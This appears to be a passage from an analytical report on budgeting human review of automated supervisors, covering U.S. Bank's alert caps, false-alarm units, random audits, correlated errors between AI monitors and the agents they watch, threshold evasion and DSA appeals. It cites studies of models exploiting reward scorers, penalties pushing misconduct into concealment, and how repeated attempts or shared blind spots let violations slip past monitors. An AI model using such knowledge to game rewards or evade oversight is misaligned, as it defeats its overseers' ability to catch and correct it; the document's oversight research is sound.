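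If 1% of runs were unsafe, each additional violation that full auditing caught would take about 38 million tokens and 67 more false alarms. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the tokens would cost $190. At five minutes per alarm and $50 an hour, a person's time on the false alarms would cost about $280. Much of the cost of more machine review can therefore fall on the people who read its alarms. (The test had only 68 safe runs, so the difference in false alarms is eight against four, and the figure of 67 is very rough.)

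### U.S. Bank's alert caps

The best-documented case of a budget that was too small is at U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States. Two 2018 documents describe how the budget worked: the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, and the *Complaint* from the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York.

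From 2004 the bank ran its transactions through a commercial program called SearchSpace. One part scored account activity every month and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts, as the vendor recommended. That number fell from a high of 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. A second part applied 22 rules for suspicious patterns, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that raised the most. It also suppressed any new alert from these rules on an account that had already triggered one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a report.

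The caps matched the size of the staff. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had about 30. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts staff worked depended increasingly on staffing levels, and called this "a risk item". In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work told the chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin" and that more alerts were "imminent and necessary".

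The bank knew it was missing suspicious transactions because it had run below-threshold tests since 2007. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney's complaint gives a range of 30% to 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests and kept the caps.

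To apply the marginal rule, suppose an investigator cost $50 an hour and took four hours to review an alert, so each review cost $200. At a yield of 50%, two reviews produced one report, so stopping there made sense only if another report was worth less than $400. The law set a maximum civil penalty of at least $25,000 for each wilful failure to file. If that roughly measures what a missing report costs the public, the bank should have continued until the yield fell to 0.8%. If each review had cost ten times as much, the stopping point would still have been 8%.

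The bank may have calculated differently, because it paid for every review but would pay for a missing report only if a regulator found out. With the same figures, leaving a 50% alert unread was cheaper for the bank if the chance of discovery was below 1.6%. The bank also took steps to keep that chance low. Managers discouraged their successors from disclosing the caps to the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the compliance chief removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

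The 50% figure covered only the cases nearest the limits, and the yield falls further down the list, so it didn't justify reading everything. In 2014 a consultant sampled 68 accounts that the rules had flagged but the caps had excluded, and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 38% of them. For the monthly scores, the figure was 22% of 97 accounts. The consultant also estimated that a limit of 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500 would have produced 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. The higher limit would have added at most 16,500 alerts, so at least 3.4% of them would have led to a report. The right response to a 50% yield was to lower the threshold by a step, test again and repeat.

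The OCC later required the bank to re-examine several six-month periods. This review raised 24,179 new alerts and led to 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of transactions, a yield of 8.8%. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of those reports to the alert limits. The others concerned high-risk customers and money transfers, including transfers by non-customers that no threshold could have caught because the bank had never fed them into SearchSpace. At four hours each, the new alerts would have taken one person about 48 years and cost $4.8 million, so the caps saved a lot of work but very little money compared with what followed.

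FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty in February 2018. It required a separate payment of $70 million and treated the rest as settled by the parent company's payments, including a $528 million forfeiture, under an agreement with prosecutors. The OCC assessed its own $75 million penalty. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and the OCC had repeatedly warned the bank against basing the extent of its monitoring on staffing levels.

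Half of the sampled cases led to reports, but a bank must report mere suspicions, so some of those cases may not have been crimes. Reporting them earlier also might not have stopped anything. $L$ is therefore very uncertain, but at a 50% yield $L$ would have to be extremely small to justify the cap.

### Counting alarms by action or by session

A budget also needs a unit. A supervisor may score every action of an AI agent, while a reviewer has to read the whole session to judge one of them. If a session has $n$ acceptable actions and the false-alarm rate per action is $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

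$$1-(1-f)^n,$$

provided the errors are independent. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per action becomes 40% over ten actions and 64% over twenty.

The detector in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* has a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, but it flagged 59% of the sessions in which the agent leaked nothing. Those sessions had a median of 23 scored calls. For 1,000 such sessions of 23 calls each, an operator would have to review about 1,150 flagged calls, or 590 flagged sessions if they reviewed whole sessions instead. If a call takes one minute to check and a session takes twenty, reviewing the calls would take about 19 hours and reviewing the sessions almost 200.

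An operator that can review or halt only one harmless session in twenty needs a much stricter threshold than a nominal 5% false-alarm rate per call. At that nominal rate, the detector caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. At a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless sessions, it caught only 10 of 38 leaking sessions in time. This second threshold was set using the same sessions on which the result was measured, and an operator can't set one that way. A threshold chosen on the detector's training sessions flagged 29% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, nearly six times the intended workload.

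Gao found a smaller overrun on separate data, where a monitor calibrated to at most 10% false alarms produced 19% on new cases. Reviewers therefore need spare capacity, or a rule for which alarms to drop when there are more than forecast.

### Supervisors with few distinct scores

A threshold can produce exactly 100 alarms only if the hundredth-highest score is higher than the next one. Suppose an AI monitor rates 10,000 sessions from 1 to 10 and gives 300 of them a 10. A threshold of 10 produces 300 alarms, and any higher threshold produces none.

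Scores that look continuous can have the same problem. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined the probability of "yes" that AI judges gave when checking answers to maths problems. For one model, 1,270 of 1,319 probabilities were within 0.02 of zero or one, and the whole set contained only 144 different values. Much of the ranking among the top cases therefore depends on tiny differences between probabilities close to one.

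The operator can draw 100 of the 300 tied sessions at random, which will catch about a third of the violations among them. This keeps to the budget and treats the tied sessions equally, but ignores any information that could separate them. The operator can also run the monitor several times on each session and average its scores, as Pramod and colleagues did with their scale of 1 to 10. Averaging takes more computing and helps only if the scores vary in a way that reflects the risk. A different signal, such as the amount of money at stake, may break the ties better.

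### Keeping some reviews for random audits

If reviewers read only the highest-scoring cases, the operator learns nothing about the rest. A new kind of fraud that scores low will go unnoticed, and any retraining on reviewers' decisions will use only the kinds of case that the supervisor already flags. Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases prevents this. By the marginal rule, the operator gives up the violations that those reviews would have found at the bottom of the ranked list. If the yield at the bottom is 0.5%, moving 100 reviews to a random sample gives up only half a violation on average. At U.S. Bank's yield of 50%, it would give up 50 reports, so a bank in that position should use its next reviews on cases just below the threshold.

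Random audits rarely find rare misses (see the section on measurement), but they are good at finding failures that affect a large share of cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether people understand the research that AI systems produce, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the cases fail. A small reserve of random audits would probably reveal that a supervisor had stopped working for a payment type that made up a large share of traffic.

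An operator can also scale up the number of violations found in a random sample to estimate the total. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased only if an agent can't tell beforehand which of its actions the operator will audit. The simplest way to ensure that is to choose the sample after the actions have taken effect.

### How often an audit has to happen to deter

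Random audits can also prevent violations by making them unprofitable. Suppose a violation brings a gain $g$ if nobody audits it. If someone does, the violator loses the gain and pays a penalty $P$. With an audit probability $a$, the expected profit is $(1-a)g - aP$, which is negative when

$$a > \frac{g}{g+P}.$$

If a manipulative order earns a trading firm $10,000 and the penalty is $90,000, auditing just over 10% of orders is enough to deter it. This assumes that an audit always recognises a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time, so the chance of detecting a given deficiency is only 32%. If audits of the trading firm's orders also recognised 80% of violations, the audit rate would need to be just over 12.5%.

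An audit programme that deters violations well will find very few, so it will look wasteful by the marginal rule. If the auditor can change its audit rate, it will audit less to save money once violations become rare, and violations will then become worthwhile again. In the standard model, the share of cases that are violations settles at $c/L$, where the auditor is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing. Raising the penalty doesn't lower that share, because the auditor responds by auditing less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a model of an AI system and its auditor. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people facing higher penalties committed fewer violations than the theory predicts, so the paradox is probably weaker in practice. An operator can avoid it by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping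 to it even when the audits find nothing.

The formula only works if someone weighs the gain against the penalty. A trading algorithm is usually run by a firm that would pay the fine and can change the code, so the formula applies to the firm. It is little help against a spam account that costs almost nothing to replace. If a fraudulent post earns $1 and losing the account costs ten cents, the audit probability has to exceed 91% to deter the fraud, and the platform might as well check every post.

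More audits won't deter an AI agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread its instructions. Kolt (2026) argues more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. Audits still help the operator find and repair the agent's mistakes, and they can deter the developer if the developer pays for the damage.

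Training is a partial exception, because a penalty during training can change how a model behaves. In Wang, Du and colleagues' *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), small language models learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored their answers. An audit replaced that score with a more reliable one and fined the model for the part of the difference between the two scores that exceeded a tolerance. Wang and colleagues varied the audit probability and the size of the fine but kept their product constant. In the simplest theory of deterrence, this variation should make no difference.

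| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the result to the original model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how training works. The model never learns the odds of an audit and only experiences its results, so when penalties are rare and enormous, a few examples dominate an update. Under the deterrence formula, an operator could halve its audits by slightly more than doubling the penalty, but that exchange seems unreliable for a model in training. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows in a model that penalties can also replace open misconduct with concealed misconduct.

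Random audits helped about as much per audit as targeted ones in the same experiment, and their number was easier to control. Wang and colleagues set the targeted rule to select 5% of answers for audit, but the share rose to 8.2% as the model changed during training.

### A fixed budget or one that grows with risk

A fixed budget is easy to plan, and it protects reviewers from the load at which, as the previous section described, they begin to approve almost everything. It also stops a faulty update from setting off enough alarms to use up a year's money in a week. Its weakness is that the number of reviews stays the same even when the number of violations changes. U.S. Bank's 500 alerts a month may once have been a sensible number, but the bank could not have learned from the arrangement itself when that number was no longer sensible.

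A budget can also be so small that it achieves hardly anything. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models agents who gain by misreporting their type, and finds a minimum budget below which all of them claim to be the highest type. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that redesigns its violation after each sanction. Below a certain level of investment, better detection can give the regulator more work without reducing the harm. When too few people are available to review what an AI system flags, its false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. An operator may therefore gain nothing from buying a more sensitive supervisor without adding reviewers.

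Both results are theoretical, and neither gives a number an operator could use. But they count against the common compromise of increasing automated detection every year without adding reviewers.

A more workable arrangement limits the load on each reviewer and lets the total load vary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. It also recommends tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many planted errors they catch, and requiring a response when the load exceeds the limit. The operator could hire more reviewers, improve the supervisor or slow down the supervised system. Slowing the system down is often the quickest option for an AI agent, since the operator can queue risky actions or run fewer agents until the reviewers catch up.

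The operator can then use below-threshold tests to set the total budget. If the yield just under the threshold is well above $c/L$ in two consecutive tests, the budget should grow, and if it is well below, the operator can cut it. A rough value for $L$ is enough when the result is as clear as U.S. Bank's. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor sent about 1,000 cases to human review in five months, out of tens of millions of agent runs, or fewer than one in 10,000. At five minutes each, that is under 17 hours of work a month. So few cases could mean that the agents behave very well or that the threshold is much too high, and a few hundred reviews just below the threshold would help to tell which.

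If the review budget rises with measured risk, the people who pay for it have a reason to avoid measuring. U.S. Bank ended its tests when the results suggested it had more work to do, and it let the employee who managed SearchSpace write the program's validation reports, which a colleague then signed. The tests should therefore continue on a fixed schedule, overseen by someone who isn't responsible for the cost of the reviewers, and the results should go to the board or the regulator as well as to the department whose budget they would change.

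## Repeated attempts and shared blind spots

A miss rate describes a single violation, but a system that acts thousands of times may attempt many. If a supervisor misses a share $m$ of violations and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ violations gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

The first row of the table uses the 17% that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real cases.

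| Miss rate | 3 violations | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17% | 43% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Here $k$ counts violations, not actions. At the base rate in the first section's table, a system that takes ten million actions attempts 1,000 violations. Keeping the chance of any miss below 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.005%, and showing that a supervisor achieves that rate would take about 58,000 test violations without a miss.

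Not every operator needs such a low rate. If each miss does a small, separate harm, the operator should care about the expected number of misses, which is $km$ whether or not the misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss matters more if the first miss does most of the damage, as when an agent publishes a company's customer records.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula can be wrong in either direction. If a supervisor always gives the same verdict on the same action, an agent that repeats a violation ten times has the same 17% chance of success as one that tries it once. Violations also differ in how hard they are to detect. Suppose four fifths of violations each have a 1% chance of getting past the supervisor and the other fifth each have an 81% chance, which averages 17%. An agent that picks one violation at random and attempts it ten times then has a 28% chance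 of success. The formula's 84% still applies if the agent picks a different violation at random for each attempt.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a similar pattern in language models' repeated attempts at maths and coding problems. On any one problem, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% exponentially, but the average over many problems rises much more slowly because each attempt at some of them has only a tiny chance of succeeding.

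The formula underestimates the risk if the supervised system learns from being blocked. If the miss rate starts at 17% and rises by five percentage points after each block, the chance of at least one miss is 53% after three attempts and over 99% after ten. A limit on repeated blocks, like the one in auto mode, shortens the series of attempts within a session but doesn't limit the number of sessions.

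Large volumes also produce cases that no test included. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a given harmful behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast risks at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. An operator could probably forecast a supervisor's misses in the same way, by extrapolating from the violations it is most likely to miss rather than from the average.

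### When the supervisor shares the system's mistakes

A supervisor may also fail on exactly the decisions that the supervised system gets wrong, especially if both are language models with similar training. Let $p$ be the share of decisions that the supervised system gets wrong and $q$ the share that the supervisor would get wrong. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both systems fail on exactly the same decisions. Then

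$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

If the system and its supervisor each get 10% of decisions wrong and $\rho=0$, both fail on 1% of decisions. If $\rho=0.5$, both fail on 5.5%. Dividing by the system's error rate $p$ gives the miss rate, the share of the system's mistakes that the supervisor misses, which rises from 10% to 55%. The supervisor's own error rate is 10% in both cases, so a test on another system's mistakes could easily fail to reveal the difference. The operator has to measure the miss rate on the supervised system's own mistakes.

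A moderate correlation can be even worse when the supervised system is more accurate than its supervisor. With $p=5\%$, $q=17\%$ and $\rho=0.5$, both fail together on 4.9% of decisions, so the supervisor misses almost all of the system's mistakes.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting program takes the majority answer. The reliability expected from this method depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

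In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Different students had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

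Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many had computed the wrong kind of circle around three points, a mistake that appeared across different agents and programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and voting easily corrects a fault that only one program has. Voting was less effective against the shared fault, and 32% of the groups failed at least once, compared with 44% of single programs.

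In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

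### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a rather weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when the models came from different companies. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

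Such similarity affects how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that is legitimate, because a good judge will resemble a good model, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. They also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as capability increased.

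Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. On two other sets of questions,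 the best single model beat the panel.

Even accurate pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group of models fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, about twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. That ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and the true ratio would be lower if a few entries in the answer key were wrong. An operator with several supervisors should still count how often they all fail together instead of estimating it from pairwise correlations.

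The most extreme case of similarity is a model that supervises itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier output than in a new conversation. In one coding test, models distinguished working code from failing code almost perfectly in a new conversation (AUROC 0.99), but less well when they rated the code in the same response that produced it (0.89). Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was much weaker for actions that other models or people had produced, so tests on a fixed set of examples can overstate how well a model monitors itself. Using a separate conversation, as auto mode's classifier already does, is an easy way to remove this bias, but it doesn't remove the mistakes that come from shared training.

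### Remedies and their costs

Using a supervisor from another model family probably does little to reduce shared blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families on the same true and false claims, using two methods to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one method, pairing across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which families the models belong to.

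Lower accuracy can easily cancel the benefit of lower correlation. If the supervised system and its supervisor each get 10% of decisions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula implies that both fail on 4.2% of decisions. If a supervisor from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 but gets 15% wrong, both fail on 4.3%. The less accurate supervisor may also raise more false alarms. Chen found that a diverse group beat a highly correlated one when the models were equally good, so diversity is useful if the operator doesn't have to give up accuracy to get it.

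Giving supervisors different information can help more. Three models that read the same incorrect invoice are likely to make the same mistake, but one that checks the company's own supplier records may notice the error. Zanolini (2026) tested payment approvals in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. At the same level of safety, requiring approvals based on two separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. However, the operator has to maintain the extra records, and outdated ones will cause false alarms.

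Simple fixed rules are useful because they don't share a language model's habits. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly by checking whether a value was the right kind for its field. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%. One added sentence telling them what to compare raised their scores to almost 100%, so they could evidently make the check but didn't do so without being told. A program makes the same check every time, but it misses violations its author didn't foresee.

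Suppose an operator adds a fixed rule alongside the supervising classifier in the first section's table and blocks an action if either flags it. The rule flags 30% of violations and 0.5% of acceptable actions. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it catches three of the ten violations the classifier missed and adds about 4,950 false alarms, or 1,650 for each extra violation caught. If the operator writes the rule for the classifier's blind spot, it might catch nine of the ten with the same number of false alarms, or 550 for each. A fixed rule is therefore most useful when the operator knows what the classifier misses.

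Researchers can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept a false claim and reject its true opposite, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared mistakes.

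### Adapting to a known threshold

People and companies often change their behaviour once they know what triggers an alarm. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with $45,000 to hide may make five deposits of $9,000. This is known as structuring, and it is a crime under US law even if the money is legal.

Suppose a rule flags every payment above a limit, and in a test on past data it catches 80 of 100 illegal payments and flags 920 legal ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its precision is 8%. Once the limit becomes known, the people behind half of those 80 payments split them into smaller ones below the limit. If each split payment still counts as one violation, the miss rate rises to 60% and precision falls to about 4%. Most honest customers have no reason to change their payments, so the false alarms remain. The bank sees fewer confirmed violations and may wrongly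 conclude that crime has fallen.

Adaptation can happen without anyone intending a violation. If a trading firm revises its algorithm every time the surveillance program raises an alert, it will end up with one that rarely triggers them. Nobody can tell from the number of alerts whether the revisions removed the manipulation or only the features that the program recognises.

Lowering the limit catches some of the split payments, but it also flags more legal ones, and people can split their payments further. Changing what the supervisor counts usually works better. US banks must add up a customer's cash deposits from the same business day if they know about them, so five deposits of $9,000 in one day count as $45,000. Testing payments below the limit can show whether suspicious ones are clustering just under it, and random audits leave no fixed limit to stay under.

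The operator also has to keep measuring the miss rate, using recent violations or newly written test cases. An unchanged supervisor will score about the same on an old test set every year, however much the supervised parties have adapted. The operator needs about 200 violations in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% between them.

Keeping the threshold secret slows adaptation, but people can often work out roughly where it is from what gets blocked. Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to find out why a legitimate payment was stopped.

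## Appeals against wrongful blocks

A false alarm does less harm if someone corrects it, so a working appeal system lowers the cost that goes into the threshold. Let $q$ be the share of false alarms that the operator eventually corrects, $h$ the harm per day until then, $T$ the number of days a correction takes and $H$ the total harm of a false alarm that nobody corrects. The average cost is

$$C_{FA} = q\,hT + (1-q)\,H.$$

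Suppose a platform wrongly removes a post. Its author loses the equivalent of €1 if the platform restores the post after a day and €5 if it never does. The platform also wrongly suspends a small shop's account. The owner loses €50 for each day without it, and €10,000 in total if the platform never restores it. The table applies the cost rule to both cases, assuming a miss costs €1,000.

| | Cost of a false alarm | Block if a violation is more likely than |
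|---|---:|---:|
| Post, no appeals | €5 | 0.5% |
| Post, 30% restored after a day | €3.80 | 0.4% |
| Account, no appeals | €10,000 | 91% |
| Account, 30% restored after 90 days | €8,350 | 89% |
| Account, 30% restored after 5 days | €7,075 | 88% |
| Account, all restored after 90 days | €4,500 | 82% |
| Account, all restored after 5 days | €250 | 20% |

Appeals barely affect the threshold for the post, which was already very low. For the account, faster appeals alone lower the threshold only slightly, because nearly all the remaining harm falls on the 70% of owners who never get their accounts back. The threshold drops substantially only if nearly all owners get their accounts back quickly.

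### The appeal route under the Digital Services Act

In the EU, a user's appeal begins with the statement of reasons that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to send when they restrict a post or an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a study of what decision records should contain, the statement must include the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground and the options for redress.

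The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Article 20, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This seems to let software do much of the work. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard tallied the platforms' own reports and counted 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. At two minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 1,000 people working eight hours every day.

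A right to complain does little to help users who can't explain what went wrong. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, RTÉ reported. Meta has since promised changes to its complaint system, which the Commission accepted (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The commitments averted a fine, but Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that they don't solve the problem of wrongful account suspensions.

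A user can also take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays the costs whoever wins, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The paper argues that the fees were meant to encourage quality but now reward the number of cases instead.

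### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems by early 2026, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversal rate can't be used as the error rate for all moderation decisions because it covers only appealed decisions, and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal than people who believe they didn't.

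TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 show how much the reversal rate on appeal can differ from the error rate across all moderation actions. By Maynard's count, TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed its original decision in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. Trujillo and colleagues report that TikTok took 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the same period, so the reversals equalled about 2.8% of those actions. (TikTok entered only 169 million of them in the Commission's database, which would make the share 4.2%.) The true error rate is probably above 2.8%, because some people with good grounds never appeal, and well below 46%.

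Reversals can still set a minimum for the error rate, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows. If a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, at least 4.7% of them were wrong by its own standard, no matter which users appealed. This holds only if each reversal concerns one of those million removals and concedes a real mistake, rather than reflecting new evidence or goodwill. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, these reversals would prove that it had broken its promise, unless more than 36% of them didn't concede a real mistake. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who all work at Meta, point out that the Digital Services Act doesn't require any such promise.

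TikTok's reported precision of 97.6% implies that 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong, slightly less than the 2.8% above. But the two figures don't cover the same decisions. Some complaints come from people who reported a post that TikTok left up, and others concern removals from an earlier period. If about one in eight reversals concerned decisions other than these automated removals, the two figures would be consistent.

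A low reversal rate is also ambiguous. According to Maynard, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users appealed, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, but a platform can also lower its reversal rate by rejecting appeals against wrongful removals.

### Disputes at Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, an outside dispute body, provides a check on a platform's own reviewers. It decides whether the platform followed its own rules, and needs the disputed content to do so. According to its *Transparency Report*, it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit.

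| Dispute about | Within its remit | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The first row concerns misses. Users can dispute a platform's refusal to remove something they reported, so appeals can reveal violations that would otherwise go undetected. About 1,400 of these cases involved content reported as hate speech, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 70% of them. Its figures for each platform add up to about 1,350 misses among the 1,714 decisions it overturned after seeing the content.

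The 70% covers only posts that someone had both reported and chosen to dispute, so it isn't a miss rate for hate speech. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about content left up. The 70% may also include mistakes by human reviewers. Even so, a cluster of successful disputes can show an operator where to look for weaknesses. One of the three organisations, digiQ, mostly submitted hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platform in 84% of digiQ's cases, which suggests a weakness in moderating a language with few speakers.

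Much less information is available about account suspensions, although users sent over 14,000 requests about them. Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms for the last piece of content that led to a suspension, but they usually can't or won't provide it. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. The 35% in the table therefore comes from the small number of cases in which platforms cooperated, and may not represent the other suspensions.

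When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times in the year, out of about 10,300 decisions. Default rulings probably explain why Maynard found that 85.5% of all outside decisions in the second half of 2025 went against platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's rate against platforms would be 88% counting defaults, compared with 59% for cases in which it saw the content.

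Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily end the harm either. Decisions took 65 days on average. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 1,000 decisions for the three organisations and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Only an appeal that restores the account counts towards $q$ in the formula.

### Closed bank accounts and secret reports

A US bank that files a suspicious activity report must not tell the customer that the report exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports. These are good reasons for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistaken report.

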